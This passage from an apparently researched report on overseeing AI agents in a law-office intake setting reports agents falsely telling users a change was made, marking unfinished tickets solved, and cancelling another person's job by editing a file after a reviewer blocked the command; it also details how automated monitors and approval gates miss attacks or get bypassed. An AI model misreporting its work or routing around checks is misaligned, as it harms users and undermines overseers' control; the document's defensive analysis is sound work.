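People who considered assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts. They accepted significantly fewer than people who answered the "what if" question, but not significantly fewer than people who were asked no question. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. But in their adjusted analysis, people who considered assumptions had about half the odds of judging a draft correctly that people with no question had.

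The adjusted analysis reverses the order of all four groups in the raw results. Tasks with planted errors also come out as easier to judge, whereas the raw data show they were harder. A likely explanation is that someone coded correct and incorrect answers the wrong way round, in which case the adjusted result would favour the assumptions question. Ghosh and colleagues present the adjusted result as a real finding, but we can't draw a conclusion from the experiment until someone checks the data. Dropout may also have biased the comparison, since 45 people completed the assumptions version and 60 completed the version without questions. If impatient participants left, those who remained may have been more careful to begin with.

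Telling reviewers what they missed may help too. Halfway through the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. More of their checks addressed what could go wrong, and they recognised more of the defects that those checks exposed, though they did not check more often. Everyone received this feedback, so practice could account for some or all of the gain. An office that plants errors could test this by telling only half of its reviewers which ones they had missed.

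## Tests of agents and automated checks without human reviewers

How much harm a lapse in review can do depends on how often the agent is wrong. Researchers measure the error rate by giving agents tasks in a simulated business and comparing the final database with the correct one. They test automated checks by counting how many bad actions and how many good ones the checks block.

### How often agents leave the wrong record

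For *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), Li, Ko and colleagues wrote 507 tasks set in retail, travel, car insurance, and the internal help desks of an online bank and a consulting firm. A language model plays the customer or employee and gives some facts only if the agent asks for them. The agent has to follow a written policy and change records through tools. It fails a task if any change to the database is wrong, missing or extra, and 30 of the tasks also have requirements for the agent's final message.

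Claude Opus 5 succeeded most often, in 66.5% of runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3%, less often than the older GPT-5.4 (65.4%). At Opus 5's rate, the intake agent would get something wrong on about ten of thirty weekend messages. But the grading is strict, and some failures are minor. In one failed run, an agent correctly told a customer the status of her ticket about a missing parcel but did not follow the policy's requirement to put the ticket on hold.

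Other failed runs looked finished when they weren't. In one, an employee asked for write access to an application, and the tool returned an error because he already had read-only access. The agent told him it had updated his access, but it had changed nothing. In another, an agent marked a ticket as solved while the customer's parcel was still stuck with the carrier. In an office, that could take the case off the list staff watch.

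The failure in the insurance example is harder to spot in a log. An agent looked up a customer's history and found that she had already used both payment extensions allowed in twelve months. It wrote this in a support ticket, granted her a third extension and closed the ticket. Every tool call worked, so the log contains no error message.

Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what went wrong. On average across the models, about 80% involved a tool error, an unmet condition or a failed search that the agent did not recover from. About 10% were like the insurance case, where a change went through but left the wrong result. They counted runs with both problems only in the first group, so wrong changes are more common than the 10% suggests.

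An office could have its software alert a person when an agent reports success after an unresolved tool error. The software would have to ignore errors that the agent later fixed, because Opus 5 encountered an average of 1.7 tool errors per run. The alert would catch the false claim about the employee's access but not the third payment extension.

Scores also depend on the kind of work. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested sixteen models on 555 tasks in business systems. Their average success was 56% in customer support, the hardest area, and 77% in travel, the next hardest. The model that did best in customer support, Muse Glimmer 30B, ranked twelfth overall. Customer support is probably the closest of these areas to legal intake, so an office that chose its agent by overall rank could easily choose one poorly suited to intake.

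The software around the model also affects performance. *OfficePrism* (2026) tested 124 combinations of model, harness and tool interface on office tasks. Pass rates ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, with a median of 67.9%. The lowest score and the next lowest, 32.9%, came from the OpenClaw harness, and every other combination reached at least 53.6%. An office therefore needs results for the product it will use, since the same model may do much worse in different software.

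### Success that does not repeat

An agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time. Li and colleagues ran every task twenty times with each model, starting from a fresh copy of the database. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Average success | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Chance that a task passed once is passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 71% |
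| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 80% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 31% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 21% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average score, but Astra is far more consistent. It tends to pass a task every time or fail it often, whereas Kimi-K3 passes most tasks some of the time. If *p* is an agent's success rate on one task, its average score is the mean of *p* over all tasks, and the expected share of tasks it passes in all *k* runs is the mean of *p*^*k*.

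Suppose one agent passes half of its tasks on every run and has a 50% chance of passing each of the others. A second agent has a 75% chance of passing each task. Both average 75%. The first should pass about 52% of tasks in all five of five runs, because (1 + 0.5⁵)/2 ≈ 0.52. The second should pass only about 24%, because 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24.

This matters when an office tests an agent before putting it to use. If the office tries one message of each kind and trusts the agent with every kind it gets right, it will often trust the agent with work it does unreliably. Of the tasks Kimi-K3 passed in a single trial, only about three in ten would be ones it passed every time. Repeated trials would reveal the unreliable ones. For estimating the error rate in daily work, where the agent handles a stream of different messages, the average is a better guide than the all-runs figure.

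Success rates dropped similarly over repeated runs on two other benchmarks. *E-Bench* (2026), which also requires exact changes to records, ran each task three times. Kimi-K3 completed 87.6% of tasks at least once but only 58.8% all three times. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 59% on one run to 33% on five, and Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 54% to 27%. *Incident-Arena* has only 20 tasks, so its figures are rough. The 95% interval for Astra's single-run score runs from 43% to 74%.

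### Urgent cases ranked too low

A wrong queue or status would fail a task in Li and colleagues' benchmark, but their failure categories don't separate misrouting from other errors. *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026) tested routing more directly, in a simulation of a language model that sorts hospital outpatients by urgency. The model rated 24.6% of 248 patients as less urgent than the dataset's label. Most of these were routine complaints that it moved from medium to low, a change the paper describes as clinically defensible.

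The model also rated one critical patient as medium. The paper reports this as 7.7% of critical cases, which implies there were only 13. The 95% interval for this error rate therefore runs from under 1% to about 36%. The critical label may also be questionable, since the patient's recorded symptoms were discharge, itching and burning.

The paper recommends that a senior nurse confirm every critical and high rating before the patient joins the queue. But the patient the model missed was rated medium, so the nurse would not have seen that case. Two of the paper's other proposals are more likely to catch such a patient: an alert when someone has waited too long given their condition, and a regular audit of ratings against outcomes. The law office has the same problem if a lawyer reviews only the messages that the agent marks as urgent, because Ms Reyes's enquiry could be filed under deliveries.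 Someone would have to sample the low-priority messages too.

### A decision gate that sends proposals back

Since agents make this many errors, several teams have put software between the agent and its tools. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents one such system, a decision gate called JevAct, which works in four steps:

1. The agent proposes a message or a tool call.
2. If the proposal would change a record or hand off the case, it triggers a check. Any other proposal goes ahead.
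3. The check passes or flags the proposal.
4. The software carries out a proposal that passes. It discards a flagged one and asks the agent to try again, with a note on what was wrong.

Before the system is used, a language model turns the organisation's written policy into yes/no questions, a rule for combining the answers, and code that calculates dates, amounts and counts. During a task, the code checks the facts in the tool records. A separate "decision model" answers the questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. It gives a probability for each answer, and the check acts only on confident answers.

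At the law office, the proposal to enter 17 December would trigger a check, in which code could count ninety days from 8 September and send the proposal back. This would work only if the date of receipt was in a field the code could read. That is because the decision model can read Ms Reyes's sentence about the letter but is not meant to do the calculation.

The agent can revise a change to a record twice and a hand-off once. After that, its next proposal goes through without a check.

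*Think Before You Act* compares agents with and without the gate by the share of tasks they completed in all three runs.

| Test | Agents that improved | Claude Opus 4.6, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom support, 114 tasks | 8 of 8 | 39.5%, 80.7% |
| Tool use without a written policy, 800 tasks | 9 of 9 | 55.9%, 59.1% |
| Airline bookings, 50 tasks | 4 of 6 | 72.0%, 76.0% |

In the telecom test, agents often gave up too early, and the gate sent them back to finish the troubleshooting steps. This gain seems fragile, because when a different language model played the customer, success changed by −1.8 points (95% interval −7.9 to 4.4).

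Some of the benefit may come from making the agent try again, whether or not the check is right. To test this, the researchers sent back every airline change once without checking it. GPT-4.1's three-run success rose only from 26% to 28%, while the full gate raised it to 40%. But with gpt-oss-120b, a second try without any check helped as much as the full gate. For GPT-4.1, most of the gain came from the code checks. In a single run of the airline tasks, its success was 50% without a gate, 68% with only the code checks and 72% with the full gate.

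The decision model raised few false alarms about changes to records but missed most of the incorrect ones. On 260 logged airline actions, its questions flagged 32 of 101 incorrect changes and 2 of 159 correct ones. Forty-two of the incorrect changes violated nothing the questions covered, because the questions came from the airline's policy and the mistake was about what the customer wanted.

The check on hand-offs was less precise. In offline tests, it flagged 26% of the hand-offs in airline tasks that the agent had otherwise solved, so the researchers switched it off for airlines. A law office should also be wary of this check because passing a case to a person, which counts as a possible failure in telecom support, is often what an intake agent should do. Discouraging these hand-offs could reduce human oversight.

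Letting the last proposal through unchecked prevents a faulty check from blocking an agent forever and limits the extra cost. But the unchecked changes are those that follow two rejections, so they are probably more likely than most to be wrong. After the second rejection, the software tells the agent to answer the customer instead of calling the tool again, but this is only an instruction, with the same weakness as the one Summer Yue gave her email agent.

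The rule probably applied in few of the airline runs. The gate rejected an average of 0.39 proposals per run for GPT-4.1 and 0.08 for Opus 4.6. Since an unchecked change requires two rejections, it can have happened in at most about 20% of runs for GPT-4.1 and 4% for Opus 4.6. An office may accept an unchecked change in a draft that a lawyer will read anyway. But if the agent is about to send an email or delete a record, a second rejection should stop it and alert someone. *Think Before You Act* recommends keeping human escalation for uncertain or high-impact decisions.

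### What Anthropic's automated reviewer checks

When the automated reviewer in Claude Code blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software switches back to manual approval, or ends the process if the agent is running without a user interface. At the law office on a Friday night, stopping the agent would prevent further damage, but the remaining messages would wait until someone noticed that it had stopped.

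The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something. It also removes the results of tool calls because they may contain hostile instructions. Without those results, the reviewer can't trace where a value came from. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and it cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

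This would be a serious gap for an intake agent. The agent reads Ms Reyes's email through the mailbox tool, so the email is a tool result. A reviewer built this way would receive the calendar entry for 17 December but not the sentence in the email that gives 8 September.

Anthropic's reviewer was not designed to catch such errors in any case. Its rules, more than twenty by default, cover four kinds of action:

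- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security, for example by switching off logs
- trusting something without good reason, such as code from an unknown source
- bypassing review or affecting other people's work.

Read-only tools and actions covered by narrow standing permissions can run without review. So can edits to files inside the project folder, because programmers can inspect and reverse them later. The reviewer checks everything else in a quick first stage that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders whatever was flagged in a slower second stage.

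Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents. The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second cut this to 0.4%. The software also allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer took this as consent to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried changing the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

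Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, and Apollo tested it again. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, a figure that includes the attacks Anthropic had studied. On a separate set that Anthropic never received, the reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, where agents behave less maliciously.

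In another test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs planted hostile instructions in material that agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the reviewer, and only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it. Because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks by themselves, the test provides little evidence of how much the reviewer adds.

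On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions without a user interface, and agents built with Anthropic's development kit, still started with manual approval. Anthropic notes that its published safety data are specific to Claude Code. The data are therefore weak evidence of how well the automated reviewer handles email, calendars and client records.

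### The same change through another tool

The independent stress test in *Measuring the Permission Gate* found a gap that could affect any office's checkpoints. Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 requests with a clear purpose but often a vague scope. One asked it to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when similar jobs belonged to other people. A fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised the agent to change. The agent attempted 253 changes, 142 of which went beyond that authorisation.

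| | Unsafe changes allowed | Safe changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| Changes the reviewer checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits it did not check | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |

The last row is the most useful. In one example, the agent tried to cancel another person's job with a command, and the reviewer blocked it. But the list of jobs was also stored in a file in the project folder, and when the agent deleted the job from that file, the change went through without a check. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was not trying to evade the reviewer. When it couldn't find the usual command, it used another tool that would do what the user had asked.

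The law office could create this gap itself by requiring approval when the agent creates a calendar event but not when it edits a case record. If the case software copies deadlines from the record to the calendar, the agent can put 17 December in everyone's calendar without calling the calendar tool. A checkpoint for deadlines has to cover every tool that can change a deadline.

Ji and colleagues point out that their 81% and Anthropic's 17% measure different things. Their requests deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side, whereas Anthropic's cases came from real sessions. The test took place in April 2026, before Anthropic described its later improvements. Even so, the reviewer's 70% miss rate on changes it did check suggests that vague requests are hard for it. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with the reviewer on, compared with 29.7% with no check.

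A command can also do more than its text shows. In two cases from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Claude Code's automated reviewer allowed the exact command the user had requested, but one command also overwrote a source file and the other also deleted three database tables. The paper's own system gives its approving model a short report of a command's actual effects. In the second case, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the system blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part the user needed. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate their system, so they don't show how often such side effects occur.

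### Detecting forbidden combinations of steps

The Cumulative Consent Ledger, the approval screen that connects a pending action with the steps that led to it, relies on a software monitor to find those connections. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor without human reviewers, using 120 points in a workflow where the next action would break the user's restriction and 120 matching points where it would not.

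| | Violations | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor raised an alert | 107 | 5 |
| Monitor returned "unknown" | 6 | 2 |
| Monitor allowed the action | 7 | 113 |

The monitor detected 89.2% of the violations. It did better when the violation was visible in the request itself (38 of 40) than when the violation depended on earlier steps (69 of 80).

Hossain and colleagues then used the monitor as a gate that blocks both alerts and unknowns. For an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B, attacked runs with an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 of 120, and completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 of 120. For a second agent, unauthorised effects fell from 58 to 7 and completed tasks from 110 to 106.

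These are large reductions for a small loss of useful work, but the test favoured the monitor. Both agents used small, older models, and the 120 violations were five scripted versions of each of only 24 situations. The monitor could also observe everything the agent did. When some of the records were missing, it detected only 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, and the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks because the gate blocked so many unknowns. An office whose case database doesn't report every read and write would face the same problem. Attacks designed to get past the monitor also reduced its detection rate.

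If ten in 1,000 requests were bad, a gate with the rates in the table would stop about nine of them and block about 58 good ones. People using the ledger screen would stop about eight and block about 140 good ones. The comparison is rough because half of the cases in each test were violations and neither set of cases came from a working office.

### Blind spots and missing instructions

Automated checks have a clear advantage over people in long sessions. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the software's block rate stayed flat while the testers' refusals fell. A program that counts ninety days also counts them the same way for the thousandth message as for the first.

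But a second model may make the same mistakes as the agent, especially if both come from the same company or learned from similar text. The evidence on how much this matters is thin. In the airline tests of JevAct, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 53.3% of runs without a check, 67.3% when it also answered the check's questions, and 72.0% when Claude Haiku 4.5 answered them. The difference between the last two figures may mean that GPT-4.1 checks its own work less well than Haiku does, but with only 50 tasks it could be chance. When Haiku was the agent, it made almost no difference which of the two models answered. The code checks ran in every version and may have caught errors that both models would have missed.

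A check can also miss an agent's error if it relies on the agent's data. If the intake agent records 18 September, the date of the email, as the day Ms Reyes received the letter, code that counts ninety days from that date will confirm 17 December. The check needs the date from the letter itself or from a person who has read it.

Automated checks work less well when nobody has written down what the organisation wants. When Hossain and colleagues removed the comparison with the user's restriction, their monitor caught only 30 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, and false alarms on harmless actions rose from 5 to 15 of 120. Without a restriction such as "summary totals only" to check against, the monitor could only judge whether an action looked sensitive in general. Likewise, a check that literally applied the office's rule on confirming appointment times would still allow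 the reply to Harlow Freight.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that the monitor send its unknown cases to a person with a note of what evidence is missing. In their test, six of the eight unknowns were violations. A lawyer reviewing that queue would find something wrong in most of the items, which is unusual for people who approve an agent's actions. No one would see the seven violations that the monitor allowed, so the office would also need to review a sample of the actions that passed.

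## Engineering designs that tie an approval to the action carried out

An office can send a different letter from the one its lawyer carefully read and approved. Suppose Alice, a lawyer, approves the agent's reply to Ms Reyes, which gives 7 December as the last day to file a lawsuit and offers an appointment on Thursday. Another client then takes the Thursday slot, so the agent reopens the draft to offer Friday. It rewrites the whole paragraph, mistakenly changes the filing deadline to 17 December, and sends the letter. The activity log contains the entries "Alice approved" and "Reply sent", which are both accurate even though Alice never approved the version that was sent.

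The recipient can change too. If the mail software takes the address from the contact record when it sends the message, and a colleague has merged two contacts since the approval, the approved text goes to the wrong person. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) cites work by Kumar that reproduced swaps after approval in existing agent frameworks. Attackers can also cause such swaps. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a web page that shows a harmless recipient until the user clicks Approve, then rewrites a hidden field before the form goes out.

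The log would later reveal the wrong date only if it included a copy of what Alice saw. To prevent the mistake, software has to compare the outgoing letter with the approved one before sending it.

### The guarded-commit design

Bindschaedler and colleagues build this comparison into the workflow with a design they call a guarded commit. "Commit" here means carrying out an outside action that the office can't simply undo, such as sending a letter.

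Every decision about the letter goes into an append-only ledger, where software can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. Alice's entry records her identity, her authority to approve, the time, and the version of the office's approval rules. It also points to a snapshot of the evidence on her screen, which might include the draft, Ms Reyes's email and the conflict search.

The software identifies each stored document by its hash, a short string calculated from the content. Changing a single digit in the letter changes the hash, so comparing hashes reveals any edit. The snapshot can't show whether Alice read the evidence or what she consulted elsewhere, such as a paper copy.

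Only a separate program, the commit adapter, has the login needed to send the letter. The agent can write and revise drafts, but it must go through the adapter to send them. This partly restores the old arrangement, in which the lawyer who approved a letter also sent it. Before sending, the adapter looks up the approval in the ledger and checks four conditions. If any fails, it blocks the letter, and the workflow goes back for correction or a new review.

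The design depends on keeping that login away from the agent. If the agent can find another mailbox password in a settings file, as the PocketOS agent found its token, it can send the letter without the adapter. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with the user's own credentials within reach. They suggest three protections, which an office could combine:

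- issue the adapter a short-lived login that works for one action on one document
- block the agent's network access to the mail server, so that only the adapter can reach it
- run the agent in an isolated environment that contains no logins.

### Four conditions for sending the letter

Every path to the action has to pass through the right approval gate. A validator program checks the workflow diagram for this before the work starts. When a letter is about to be sent, the adapter also checks the path it took. Suppose paralegals may approve appointment confirmations, but only lawyers may approve letters that mention a deadline. A paralegal's approval of the Friday appointment then can't release the letter. The workflow software records the path, so the agent can't misreport it. But if the agent classified the letter as an appointment confirmation at the start, that path would require only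 a paralegal's approval, and the letter would pass.

The approval must also satisfy the version of the approval rules in force when work on the letter begins. The software records that version at the start, along with the last ledger entry it may rely on. If the office decides at noon that a partner must approve every letter about a deadline, Alice's morning approval can't release a letter begun after noon. But a letter begun before noon would apparently still go out under the old rules, because the adapter uses the version recorded at the start. An office that tightens its rules in an emergency would also have to cancel the letters in progress.

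The adapter next calculates the hash of the letter it is about to send and compares it with the hash of the one Alice approved. The version with 17 December doesn't match, whether the agent, a colleague or an attacker made the edit. If Alice corrects the draft while approving it, the ledger stores hashes of the original, her change and the result, and the adapter will send only the result. The hash should also cover the recipient and attachments. *The Verifiable Action Card* applies the same idea to forms in a browser. Its software records the approved recipient and amount, compares them with the outgoing request, and asks the user again if either differs.

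The software can reuse an earlier approval only if the rules are the same, the context matches apart from differences declared irrelevant, and the earlier reviewer's authority is still valid. When it does, it writes a new ledger entry that points to the original decision. Ms Reyes's letter contains facts about her own case, so no earlier approval would match and the letter would go to a lawyer. An automatic approval needs a rule that states which cases it covers, what its checks test, what they leave untested and how to reverse a mistake. The office might write such a rule for one-line acknowledgements that mention no dates or other parties.

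A letter or record can meet all four conditions and still be wrong because the facts have changed. When a partner took on Harlow Freight over lunch, the approved case record, the path and the rules all stayed the same, so the adapter would have opened the case. To catch the conflict, the office would have to repeat the search immediately before opening the record and make the result part of the check.

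An approved action can also have effects beyond its content. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* describes other recent designs, some of which bind an approval to the exact command and others to the effects that the command triggers. It reports that the second group addresses a failure called "approval laundering", in which the record names a command but omits what the command triggers. In the law office, if Alice approves only changing a case's status to "accepted", and that change triggers a welcome email, nobody has approved the email.

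### What the tests cover

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the validator on 999 artificial workflow diagrams, some of which they had planted with one of three kinds of fault: a missing gate, a gate of the wrong type, or a gate that covered only some of the paths. The validator accepted every sound diagram and rejected every faulty one, which shows that the checking algorithm works on these kinds of fault. The test included no agent or adapter, so it doesn't show whether an agent could get round the adapter.

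They also replayed 271,035 public traces (records of past work that people had reviewed). The software reproduced the hash of the finished content in all 252,386 traces that included it, so ledgers of this kind can preserve what a workflow produced. They used the replay to estimate how many reviews the office could skip by reusing earlier decisions and applying automatic rules.

| Type of work | Traces | Reviews skipped | Skipped reviews in which the recorded human decision was different |
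|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes by agents | 33,056 | 8.5% | about 1% |
| Machine translations | 236,532 | 25.0% | about 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 1,447 | 72.0% | about 38% |

The translation figures show a risk of automatic approval. One rule let short passages on low-risk subjects skip review if they had passed terminology and structure checks. People had made a different decision on roughly 63% of the passages this rule added. The traces don't show whether an edit corrected an error, so some edits may have been matters of taste. But even earlier decisions reused for identical source text differed from the reviewer's in almost a third of cases, so an exact match doesn't guarantee that a reviewer would decide the same way again. The ledger made it possible to trace the extra disagreements to the short-passage rule.

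None of the traces recorded the reviewers' credentials. The results show that software can build the required records from existing data, but Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare the design with a working approval system, such as GitHub's existing protections.

*Approve What, Exactly?* provides more direct evidence that binding stops swaps. It reports 27,108 scripted trials and 609 pairs of attacks from a public test set. Approvals that weren't tied to an effect always failed to stop three abuses: replacing the action after approval, using an approval twice, and stretching a permission beyond what it covered. Approvals tied to the effect stopped all three. A scripted swap will always succeed if nothing checks for it, so these results are less impressive than they sound, but they do show that ordinary approval has no built-in protection.

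Binding an approval to an action does little to help a tired reviewer. In the same trials, flooding a simulated approver with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against bound approvals. Asking for confirmation on a second device gave no measurable improvement over a trustworthy prompt on the same machine. If Alice approves 17 December without reading it, the adapter will ensure that Ms Reyes receives that date, even if it is wrong.

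### Holding the letter until someone answers

The simplest protection is to keep an unapproved letter in a state the agent can't send it from. The office's software might give each letter one of four states: draft, awaiting approval, approved or sent. The agent can edit a draft, but submitting it for approval locks the text. Any later change, even to the appointment time, returns the letter to draft and cancels any approval. Only the adapter can move a letter from approved to sent. Alice may find a second request annoying when only the appointment has changed, so the software should mark the differences from the version she approved.

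The workflow also has to stop while it waits, possibly for days, and continue from the same point. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, describes how its Step Functions service does this:

1. The workflow issues a token, which identifies the paused step, and stops.
2. A separate approval application receives the token and shows the reviewer the proposed action.
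3. The reviewer decides, and the application returns the token with a message of success or failure.
4. The workflow continues or takes the branch for a refusal.

AWS advises storing the full context, such as the sources and likely consequences, before notifying the reviewer. The approval application holds the credentials for resuming the workflow, so the reviewer never handles them. But the token identifies only the paused step, so the office still needs a hash or a locked draft to make sure the letter hasn't changed by the time the workflow resumes.

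Agents often connect to their tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP. A program called a server offers the tools, and the agent's software, called the client, calls them. In the version dated 28 July 2026, a server can respond to a call with "input required" and a question. The client collects the answer and sends the original call again with the answer attached. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, explains that neither side has to keep a connection open while waiting for the person's answer, and any working copy of the server can continue the task.

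The workflow needs a default for when nobody answers an approval request. AWS warns that without a time limit the agent can wait indefinitely. After the limit, AWS recommends alerting a second reviewer, passing the request to management or falling back on a safe outcome, which usually means blocking the action. Blocking is a sensible default for the letter to Ms Reyes but a poor one for her deadline, because the ninety days continue to run even if the request to enter 7 December expires over a holiday and the software drops it. The office should keep that request open, alert someone else and show the date as unconfirmed in the meantime.

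An approval should also expire. The agent opened the Harlow Freight case four hours after the clean conflict search, and a one-hour limit would have sent the case back to the lawyer. A shorter limit leaves less time for facts to change but causes more repeat requests for approval, so it works best with an automatic repeat of the search.

### Retries and half-finished work

Suppose the adapter sends Ms Reyes's letter, but the connection fails before the mail service confirms it. The adapter has no record of whether the letter went out. If it tries again, she may receive two copies. A second letter would only confuse her, but the same fault could cause an invoice to be paid twice.

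The usual protection against repeating an action is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every attempt at that action. If the receiving system recognises the key, it returns the earlier result instead of acting again. In the guarded-commit design, the adapter derives the key from the hash of the approval record, so repeated attempts under one approval count as the same action. This works only if the receiving system checks keys. If the office's mail service doesn't, the adapter could put the key in the message and search the sent folder before trying again, although a message still in transit might not appear there.

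MCP leaves protection against repeated calls to the people who build the software. If a connection breaks during a call, the client has to send the call again with a new request number, so the server can't use that number to recognise a duplicate. The client also repeats the original call when it resumes after a person's answer. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* relays a warning from the US National Security Agency that MCP doesn't directly enforce protection against repeats.

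A harder problem arises when a task changes several connected platforms and only some changes succeed. Suppose Alice gives a single approval for the agent to open a case record, enter 7 December in the calendar, and send Ms Reyes a letter saying the office has noted her deadline. The calendar stops responding at the second step.

| Action | State after the failure | Available repair |
|---|---|---|
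| Open the case record | Done | Mark the record "intake incomplete" or withdraw it |
| Enter the deadline | Unknown | Look for an entry with the same key, then retry if there is none |
| Send the letter | Not started | Hold it |

If the workflow carries on, Ms Reyes receives a letter about a calendar entry that may not exist. If it stops, the office has an open case with no deadline, and anyone who sees the record may assume that intake is complete. Undoing everything isn't necessarily right either, because it could erase what colleagues have since added to the record.

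A compensating step brings the systems to an acceptable state when the workflow can't finish or cleanly undo its work. Here the software could mark the record incomplete, hold the letter, and give a paralegal an urgent task containing the date. In 1987, database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described sequences built from such steps and called them sagas. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) applies the idea to agents. A planning agent divides a task into parts, and the workflow must be able to compensate for each one. The paper describes the pattern briefly and doesn't report how well it works when a system fails.

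The office should send the letter last, because a case record is easy to mark as incomplete and a calendar entry is easy to delete, but a correction can't make Ms Reyes forget what she read. The office also has to decide whether Alice's approval covers the repairs. Marking a record incomplete is probably safe without asking, but withdrawing the case could mean that nobody follows it up. An approval request for several linked actions could therefore state what will happen if one of them fails. The guarded-commit design doesn't solve this for the office, because it checks one action at a time and doesn't roll back changes in other systems.

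### What current products let a reviewer do

Wang and colleagues found several kinds of response in the products that ask for approval during a task. Their survey covers public documentation up to April 2026, so some products have probably changed since.

| The reviewer can | Examples | What an office should check |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or deny | ChatGPT Actions | Whether the prompt shows the full content and recipient |
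| Allow or deny, and have the software remember the answer | Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Manus | Which future actions the answer covers |
| Approve, edit or reject | LangChain | Whether the software carries out the edited version |
| Choose among levels, from allowing to requiring a further check | Cursor's administrator settings | Who can change the levels |
| Approve with comments | Devin, Microsoft Agent Framework | Whether the agent must ask again after acting on a comment |

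Editing works well for letters, because Alice can change 17 December to 7 December without asking the agent for another draft. Approving with a comment is riskier. If she approves the letter and adds "make it friendlier", the agent has to write text she hasn't seen. The software should treat the comment as a rejection with instructions and show her the new version.

The most common option was to remember the user's choice to allow or deny an action, which creates a standing permission. These permissions tend to accumulate, since each click widens what the agent may do. Wang and colleagues counted only two or three products of the 21 that let users narrow the permissions again. AWS advises limiting each permission to a specific command, set of values or resource, excluding high-risk actions, and allowing permissions to be reviewed and revoked. It advises against any permission that covers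 all future actions of a type. The office's permission to confirm appointment times would then apply only to replies sent to the client's own address, and the agent could not have told Harlow Freight about "the Reyes meeting".

Bindschaedler and colleagues found no product that met all four conditions of the guarded-commit design without extra work, although an office could close some of the gaps by configuring a general workflow engine. GitHub ties an approval to the state of a code change, but not to a fixed copy of the evidence, a version of the rules or the path taken. Claude Code and Cursor prompt the user before running a command, but their permission systems don't produce an approval record that an adapter could check. *Approve What, Exactly?* audited ten software environments for agents and found none that produced an approval record an outsider could verify.

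### What the Model Context Protocol enforces

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends human approval but doesn't enforce it. Its July text (Model Context Protocol, 2026) states that a person "SHOULD" always be able to deny a tool call, which in technical standards is a recommendation, while "MUST" marks a requirement. The protocol lets software developers decide how people interact with tools. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) quotes stricter wording from the November 2025 version, which required the user's consent before any tool call. According to that version, the protocol itself couldn't enforce the requirement.

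The new "input required" response gives servers a standard way to pause for a person, but servers don't have to use it. The published list of changes specifies how the answer is returned to the server but doesn't add any proof that a person gave that answer.

The protocol also lets a server label its tools to indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes can destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with outside parties. A tool without labels counts as the riskier kind in all four respects. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog stresses that these labels are hints. A server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it, so clients must distrust labels from untrusted servers. When the protocol's designers first discussed the labels, co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it couldn't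 trust.

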